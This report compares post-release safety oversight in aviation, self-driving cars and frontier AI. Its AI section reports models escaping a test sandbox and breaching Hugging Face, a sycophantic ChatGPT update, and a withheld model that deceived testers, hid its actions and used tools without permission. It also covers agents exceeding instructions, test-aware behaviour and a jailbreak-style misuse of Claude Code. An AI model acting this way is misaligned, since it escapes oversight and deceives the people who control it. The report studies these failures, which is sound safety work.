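On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descending towards Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had taken their approach clearance as permission to descend at once, while the controller expected them to stay high until they passed the mountain. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

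The FAA began inviting reports of such near misses in 1975. Few pilots wanted to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began receiving the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) also takes reports from controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, and has received more than two million.

Analysts with aviation experience read the reports and may phone the reporter for details. They send the reporter back the part of the form with their name on it, as proof that they filed the report. They then remove any other identifying information before adding the account to a public database. If a report describes a hazard someone could fix, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts the airport, the manufacturer or the FAA.

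The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend a licence over a violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, did not commit it deliberately, and has no violation on record from the previous five years. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or cases that suggest the pilot is not competent to fly, and the FAA can still record the violation if it learns of it some other way. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude by mistake therefore has a good reason to report it.

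Because reporting is voluntary, NASA cannot tell from the reports how common a problem is. If 100 pilots report a confusing sign one year and 200 the next, the sign may have misled twice as many pilots, or a magazine article may have encouraged more pilots to report it. NASA treats the number of reported events as the minimum number that occurred.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. It is independent of the FAA and can therefore criticise it. The manufacturer and the airline help to collect the facts, but the board alone decides the probable cause. It then recommends changes, and the FAA must reply within 90 days. Neither NASA nor the NTSB can order a repair, but the FAA can order one by making it illegal to fly an aircraft until its owner has done the work.

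A driverless car has no pilot to protect, and it can record its own near misses. But the company that owns the recordings may lose customers or its permit if it shares them.

### Compulsory crash reports

NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01, issued in June 2021, applies to companies that make or operate automated driving systems, and to makers of systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. A company must report a qualifying crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whether or not the system was to blame.

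At first, companies had one day to report a serious crash and ten days to send an update. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 replaced these with a single report, due within five days of the company learning about the crash. This deadline applies, for example, if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies report less serious crashes involving fully automated vehicles monthly, and since the amendment they do so only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The new threshold saves a lot of paperwork about minor damage, but it also discards some early warnings, since a car that misjudges a gap and scrapes a bollard could cause a more serious crash next time.

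On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January. The agency opened an investigation.

In this case the order worked as intended. But it covers only crashes, so a car could repeatedly run red lights without triggering a report if it never crashed.

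### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a woman crossing a road in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over to the kerb. The woman was still underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet.

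The next day, Cruise employees met officials from NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and tried to show them the full video over an unreliable internet connection. Nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first reports under the standing order also left it out. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and found no plan to deceive them. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the whole video. The DMV said it had seen only the first part and had learned about the rest from another government agency.

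On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and believed Cruise had misrepresented what happened. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. In 2024 it paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

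The repair was an ordinary software change that Cruise could have proposed at the first meeting. The fines were small for a company of its size, and losing the permit hurt it far more. The risk of losing a permit gives other companies a strong reason to disclose everything, provided they expect the regulator to find out anyway. In Cruise's case, the best record of the dragging came from the car's own cameras, and the DMV learned what it was missing only because another agency knew more.

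### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a bus that was letting children off, then drove around the front of it and past it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports of the incident as the reason. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought other Waymos had probably already done the same.

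Waymo was also investigating. It later told NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that its own monitoring had picked up the first known case on 22 September. That was the date of the Atlanta incident, though Waymo did not identify the case as that incident. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and traced them to a software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet had received by mid-September.

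The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The older feature had never caused this by itself, so testing it alone would have found nothing wrong.

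On 30 October an internal committee decided to release a fix without waiting for the next scheduled update. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case.

By then the Austin school district in Texas had its own evidence from cameras it had put on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch human drivers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By 20 November the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted in The Robot Report. Five of the 19 came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five cars may not have had the fix yet, since the rollout took another twelve days.

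The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district could not force Waymo to comply, but its letter reached NHTSA. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop at those times, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

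On 3 December, NHTSA used its legal power to demand details of every known incident, including the video and the part played by remote staff, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). If Waymo failed to answer, it could be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million. Two days later, the company announced a voluntary recall.

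All 3,067 recalled vehicles already had the new software, so the recall changed nothing in the cars. It did put the cause and date of the repair on the public record.

### A good crash rate and a bad habit

When Waymo announced the recall, it said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). It added that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Shepardson, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, 2025).

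Its crash record, though real, could not have revealed this fault. Suppose one illegal pass in a thousand ends with the car hitting a child. Fifty passes would then cause 0.05 collisions on average, and the crash rate would almost certainly look the same as before. Yet every car with the August software could make the same mistake every school day until somebody changed the software. Counting illegal passes reveals such a fault long before crash statistics do.

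Waymo could fairly point out that human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin district, told School Transportation News that the cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the programme. Human drivers account for the vast majority, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses.

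But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars in Austin. Comparing them would require knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for its figure, but the public has not seen it.

### Did the repair work?

In early December, Waymo brought two cars to an Austin school district parking lot and tested them for four hours around seven buses from different manufacturers. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations occurred afterwards. By mid-January, the district had counted 24.

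One of these, on 12 January 2026, was a different kind of failure. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and three cars then passed in another lane. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car passed before the agent answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

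In November Waymo had repaired software that made cars drive on when it classified them as blocking the bus. Here the software had correctly stopped the car and requested help, but a person gave the wrong answer. Engineers who tested only the original fault could have found that the repair worked while cars were still passing buses. To find out whether children were safer, they had to count every pass, whatever its cause. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the January incident. Waymo said it would continue to cooperate with the investigation, and it has worked with the district to test how its cars respond to different patterns of bus lights.

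On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency knew about happened after Waymo reported that the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The repair may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and the period since then was much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next ten. Most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70 per cent. NHTSA keeps its total confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures.

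Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how many school buses the cars encountered. By the 3/p rule, about 3,000 encounters without a violation would support a claim of fewer than one failure in a thousand, and Waymo may well have had that many. However, a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer sees it.

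### California closes the freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past on-ramp closure signs into construction zones, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th, according to the company's chronology in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis Because They Could Drive Into Closed Highway Construction Lanes*. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some safeguards in place, but its cars entered active construction zones in California on 18 May.

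In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) counted more than a dozen incidents in the two states since early April. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. According to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, the company stressed that it had restricted freeway trips voluntarily and had itself reported the problem to regulators. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June.

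The incidents happened again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars entered closed lanes in eight cases between 1 October and 6 November. There were three more cases on 9 November, when cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. A day later, another Waymo briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic.

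On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driving on California freeways. It called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the ban would last until Waymo showed it had taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Highway 101 and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, adds that Waymo would continue testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Waymo also stopped freeway trips elsewhere in the country.

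On 19 November Waymo filed a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, and was still working on the repair, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The same day, Waymo filed a separate recall, following a collision, over how its cars respond to police directing traffic by hand. It had finished installing the fix for that problem on 6 November.

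The DMV narrowed the cars' operational design domain by closing the freeways to them. This protects road workers immediately, even before anyone understands the fault. The Austin district had asked for a similar but much milder restriction, a few hours a day without driverless cars, but it had no permit that it could revoke.

The ban also puts the burden of proof on the company, because Waymo's cars must stay off the freeway in California until it shows that its repair works. In the school bus case, the cars keep driving while NHTSA tries to establish whether the repair was adequate. Requiring proof first is harder on a company whose repair is sound, but it is reasonable once an earlier repair has failed to stop the incidents.

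The ban also adds a safety risk, because cars that avoid freeways make longer trips on streets with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's published crash comparison leaves out freeways, so outsiders can't weigh this added risk against the danger to road workers. Even so, the DMV had good reason to act, because restrictions, a recall and a software update had not kept the cars out of closed lanes.

### Incidents that nobody reports

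Austin's evidence depended on a camera on every bus. Waymo operates in 15 cities, and in a place without such cameras the same fault could go officially unrecorded. The number of citations in a city therefore depends partly on how carefully anyone is checking for violations.

Companies can also report late. In August 2025 NHTSA began auditing Tesla because many of its crash reports under the standing order had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. A company that monitors its cars closely finds more incidents than a careless one, so it looks worse if regulators or journalists compare only the totals.

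Reports from people outside the company reduce this problem. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, even if there is no crash. The California DMV's new rules, adopted in April, also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report more data, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

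With two separate sources, a regulator can estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose bus cameras record 20 illegal passes and a company's own monitoring finds 30 in the same places and months, with 15 on both lists. The cameras caught half of the company's 30. If they also caught half of all the passes, there were about 40 in total. The two lists together contain 35, so both sources missed about five. This estimate assumes that the cameras are no more likely to catch a pass the company found than one it missed. The true number is probably higher, because a pass that is easy for a camera to see may also be easy for the company's software to spot.

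NHTSA asked for the information needed for such an estimate. Its December 2025 letter required Waymo to explain whether it first learned of each incident from its own monitoring or from a complaint. If Waymo learned of most incidents from complaints, its monitoring was missing behaviour it was supposed to catch.

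## What do frontier AI developers do after release, and what has it caught?

Frontier AI developers usually test a model, let their own staff use it, offer it to selected customers and then open it to the public. Afterwards they monitor how people use it, ban accounts that abuse it and return to an older version if the new one causes problems. These practices have caught problems. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users and encouraged harmful impulses. But developers rarely publish the results a model must achieve to move to the next stage, and the law does not require every serious incident to be reported.

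### The stages of a release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the process into research, internal use and release to customers. During research, models run in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to isolate them from other systems. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and that training stops automatically if monitoring shows that a model has got online anyway. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

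OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a sandbox failure in 2026. The company was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards turned down to make the test realistic. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Limiting customers' access could not have prevented the breach, because it happened during an internal test.

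Some of the later steps are gates, meaning that the release stops unless the model meets a stated condition. Others are customs, which the company follows but could skip or shorten. OpenAI's documents describe the following steps:

| Step | What OpenAI does | Published condition for going further |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Measures whether the model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, or escape human control | The risk left after safeguards must be acceptable |
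| Behaviour tests | Looks for faults such as deception and flattery | Serious faults can block a release, but there is no published pass mark |
| Internal use | Lets staff use the model under close monitoring | The same risk condition, in some cases |
| Selected users | Gives some people or organisations early access | None |
| Small experiment | Compares the new model with the old one among a few users | None |
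| General release | Opens the model to everyone | None beyond the earlier checks |
| Monitoring | Uses automated detection, human review and investigations | A new risk assessment if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold (EU only) |

### How the main gate works

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains the risk condition. It covers severe harm, such as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers by what they can do. In cyberattacks, a tier 2 model can automate an attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and a tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI has similar tiers for weapons and loss of control, though it calls most of the loss-of-control ones exploratory. It has none yet for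 harmful manipulation, such as influencing elections.

OpenAI can still release a model in a high tier if the model's safeguards reduce the risk enough, so it has to judge how well those safeguards will work against people who try to bypass them. The framework gives no number for acceptable risk and describes the judgement about tiers as "holistic". Waymo doesn't publish its numerical targets either, but it can compare its results with the crash rate of human drivers, while nobody has a comparable rate for AI-assisted attacks.

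OpenAI has treated a model as having reached a new tier when it could not rule that out. It also treats a test result as the minimum a model can do, because users may find better instructions or connect the model to more powerful tools. A risk assessment can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same. The company must write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable events would undermine that reasoning, much as engineers do in a dynamic safety case.

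This kind of gate covers only dangers that someone has thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

OpenAI also judges its own product. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an older document that still applies alongside the new one, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's condition for release has some legal force, because California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. OpenAI could be breaking the law if it released a model that failed that condition.

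But OpenAI also writes its Preparedness Framework and can change it. On 18 August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached Critical, the framework's highest level for cyberattacks. At that level OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development as well as after release. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The new version could well be stricter, and OpenAI was also adding monitoring that takes about 20 per cent more computing. Still, a company that rewrites a rule while a model it may apply to is awaiting release may be tempted to fit the rule to the model. Waymo tries to avoid this by having its Safety Board approve targets before an evaluation begins.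 OpenAI has a weaker safeguard, a promise to publish material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with reasons, within 30 days.

### Selected users first

Developers can tightly restrict access to a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it to about a dozen partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and repair flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

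These terms work somewhat like a self-driving car's operational design domain, except that they limit who may use the model and for what, rather than the streets and weather in which a car may drive. They also give defenders a head start, but only until another developer releases something similar.

Restricted access is a less useful test of a wider release than Microsoft's rings or LinkedIn's random samples, which are meant to show how a change will affect later users. Anthropic chose its partners because they could do the most good with the model. A security team at a large company does not behave like a criminal or a lonely teenager, so months of safe use by such partners would be weak evidence of what the public would do.

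Governments have begun to influence this stage. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The request covered only that model and set no standard for later ones.

### Usage monitoring and bans

After releasing a model, developers use programs called classifiers to flag suspicious conversations, and staff investigate the worst cases. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It concluded that a group backed by the Chinese state was using the agent to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a security company and had split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified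 them, warned the targets and contacted the authorities.

Monitoring limited the harm here, but the attackers had already broken into a few of their targets. The case also doesn't show how many similar attacks went unnoticed. A high number of bans, like a high number of crash reports, may reflect careful monitoring or a large problem.

Because harmful users are rare, even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a service has 500 million users and one in 100,000, or 5,000 people, is planning serious harm. A classifier that flags 99 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 4,950 dangerous users and about 500,000 innocent ones. If the developer banned every flagged account automatically, it would ban about a hundred innocent people for each dangerous one, so it needs human reviewers or further automated checks, which take time.

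A ban is also easy to evade if the user can open another account. If people can download a model's weights, the developer cannot monitor how they use the model on their own computers.

### The flattering update

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which was then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

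The cause was probably a change in training. OpenAI improves its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and how recent its data was. Each change looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The new signal probably pushed the model further toward flattery, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

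The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, and users who tried the new model in a small experiment seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but those who explained their concern mentioned its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but its release process did not test for it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

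The experiment was a poor test for this fault because it measured users' ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model. Engineers had just trained the model partly on such ratings, so if it had learned to win approval through flattery, the flattery would have raised its score. A larger experiment would have made these measurements more precise but no better at detecting the fault. Facebook's engineers had a similar problem in 2018, when they used comments to judge a new ranking that itself rewarded comments.

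OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. Some users therefore had the sycophantic model for three days before the first correction and for up to five days in total. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

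Five days is quick compared with Waymo's eight weeks for the school bus software. But OpenAI had released the update to everyone in two days, and it then took about two more days to recognise the fault. A slower release would have exposed fewer people if staff were reading what those people wrote as well as counting their ratings.

Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned to let volunteers try some models before release, and promised to announce even small updates. Most importantly, it committed to blocking a release over faults such as deception, even when it could not measure the problem well and the user experiments looked good. Until then, it had mostly used tests for such faults to track progress, and the results had not directly blocked releases.

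### Three faults in Claude

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic eventually found three faults in the systems that run the models. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the software picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

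The faults overlapped. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's dates for two of them. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and worsened from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company added an older model, Opus 3, to the models affected by the second fault on 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September.

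Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the faults were intermittent and at first looked like normal variation. Suppose, for example, that a model normally solves 80 per cent of test tasks, and a fault halves its success on one request in a hundred. Its overall score falls to 79.6 per cent. In a test of 1,000 tasks, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, which would hide the drop. By the formula that Microsoft's engineers use for rollouts, Anthropic would need about 160,000 tasks from before the fault and another 160,000 from after it to detect the drop. But a user whose requests kept going to a faulty server would notice within minutes.

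Anthropic also runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so the same model could behave differently for different users. One user might report strange characters and another weak code, and fixing one problem would not fix the other.

Because none of the faults lay in the models, a developer could have repeated every release test on the same weights in a laboratory and found nothing, much as CrowdStrike's staged rollout of Falcon could not reveal what a later data file would do. To find such faults, a developer has to test the live service, for instance by sending identical questions to different groups of servers and comparing the answers. This comparison can expose a fault that is obvious in one group but barely affects the overall average.

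### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had chosen not to release GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The company had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the new model gave up on tasks less readily than before, an advantage the company had to weigh against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

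*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays more detail from the *Wall Street Journal*. In internal tests, the model did not follow instructions closely enough. It was more deceptive than OpenAI would accept and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done during a task. It also used outside tools and services in ways beyond its assignment, without asking permission.

Persistence and overreach can be hard to tell apart. An agent asked to update a company's sales figures may find that it lacks permission to open the file. A less persistent model reports the problem and stops, while a more persistent one may look for another way in, such as an employee's saved password. Training that rewards finished tasks favours the more persistent model unless it also penalises such workarounds.

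This is good evidence that behaviour tests at OpenAI can now stop a release. In April 2025 the company released a model despite its testers' doubts, but seventeen months later it held back GPT-6.1, a more valuable model, because of its test results. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI has not published the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell how narrowly it failed or whether GPT-6.2 had to meet the same one.

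The tests also don't catch everything. A week before the announcement, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. Beaumont reports that training was to resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards. Tests of deception have a particular weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in use.

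### What developers must report

Three sets of rules cover incidents with frontier models, though New York's does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

| Rules | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police |
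| New York, RAISE Act | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours after establishing that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| | A death | 10 days | The same |
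| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | The same |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The EU deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. The Act itself requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the code, a developer must also send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

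California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, while OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The outcomes differed because the two sets of rules define reportable incidents differently. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so in California only the category for deceptive models could have applied, and its conditions are narrow. The EU code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which applies whether or not anyone is injured.

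California's threshold is therefore too high to capture most near misses. An AI system that escapes its sandbox and breaks into another company is a warning about what a more capable one might do. A high threshold can spare officials a flood of trivial reports, but a narrow definition of what must be reported could do the same. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. This definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in without covering every wrong answer. The US agencies recommend that developers notify the government and share information publicly, but their guidance is voluntary.

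A report to a regulator may never reach the public. California exempts the reports from its public records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and removes the companies' identities. GovAI notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by developers, government evaluators, and the companies that rogue agents broke into. The EU rules don't require an independent investigation like the one the NTSB carries out after an air crash.

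### What public incident records show

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported failures and harms, run by a non-profit and drawn largely from press coverage. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) compared 480 of its incidents from 2020 to 2026, involving many kinds of AI, with the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework. They did not examine SB 53 or the RAISE Act. They removed cases of deliberate misuse, then used software to search the reports for keywords suggesting that a company had monitored its system, notified someone or withdrawn the product.

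In 77 per cent of the incidents, there was no sign of the monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Of the incidents serious enough to require a report, 83 per cent showed no sign of one. Companies recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5 per cent of cases, usually after harm had occurred and under outside pressure.

These figures come from what journalists and others wrote down. A company may monitor its product carefully without press coverage, or report to a regulator confidentially, so missing evidence does not prove that it broke the rules. Some of the rules also did not exist at the time, since the EU adopted the AI Act only in June 2024.

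The companies' own monitoring detected 24 of the 480 incidents. Outsiders, such as users, journalists and researchers, found the rest. This fits the sycophancy and Claude cases, in which users' complaints played a large part. But the figure understates how often internal monitoring works, because a fault that a company finds and repairs before anyone else notices is unlikely to enter the database.

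Mumtaz and colleagues put more weight on a comparison of compliance with the AI Act's monitoring rule. They classed 87.5 per cent of the internally detected incidents as fully or partly compliant, against 5.3 per cent of the others, and suggest that internal monitoring may be the most effective improvement a company can make. They warn that 24 cases is a small sample and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. A more basic problem is that their evidence of monitoring included how each incident came to light. A company that detected its own incident would count as having monitored its system almost by definition, so the method could account for most of the gap.

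## Which of these practices carry over to frontier AI?

Incident reporting carries over best to frontier AI, and advance approval of changes worst. Operating limits, runtime monitors and staged rollout work only for some uses of a model and some kinds of harm. Much depends on whether the harm from a failure would be small enough to accept while the developer learns from it.

### When learning from use works

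David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. At first, people can easily change a technology but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so many people may depend on it that it is hard to change. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) proposes treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. It lists sixteen conditions for doing this responsibly, including monitoring the effects, containing the harm, expanding gradually, and being willing as well as able to stop.

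The record of cars, aircraft and online platforms suggests six conditions under which engineers can safely learn from failures in use:

1. Each failure does limited harm. A video that won't play annoys a customer, while a driverless car can kill someone.
2. Failures come to light soon. Netflix detected a playback bug in seconds, but Facebook needed months to learn what its 2018 ranking had done.
3. Early use resembles later use. Falcon's staged rollout missed a fault because nobody had yet used the input that triggered it.
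4. The developer can reverse the release, and reversing it also ends the harm.
5. A safe fallback exists, such as stopping a car at the roadside.
6. The system behaves the same whether or not somebody is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because their software recognised emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only then.

Frontier AI meets these conditions in some cases and not in others, so most of the verdicts below are mixed.

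| Practice | Does it carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Partly | Developers can limit users, tools and permissions, but can't list the situations a general-purpose model will meet |
| Runtime monitor with fallback | Mostly for chatbots, partly for agents | A chatbot can usually refuse safely, but an agent that stops halfway through a task may leave damage |
| Staged rollout | For common, visible harms | A small first stage will probably miss rare harms, and hidden ones may appear after the last stage |
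| Change control plan | For small repairs, but not for new models | Retraining can change many behaviours at once |
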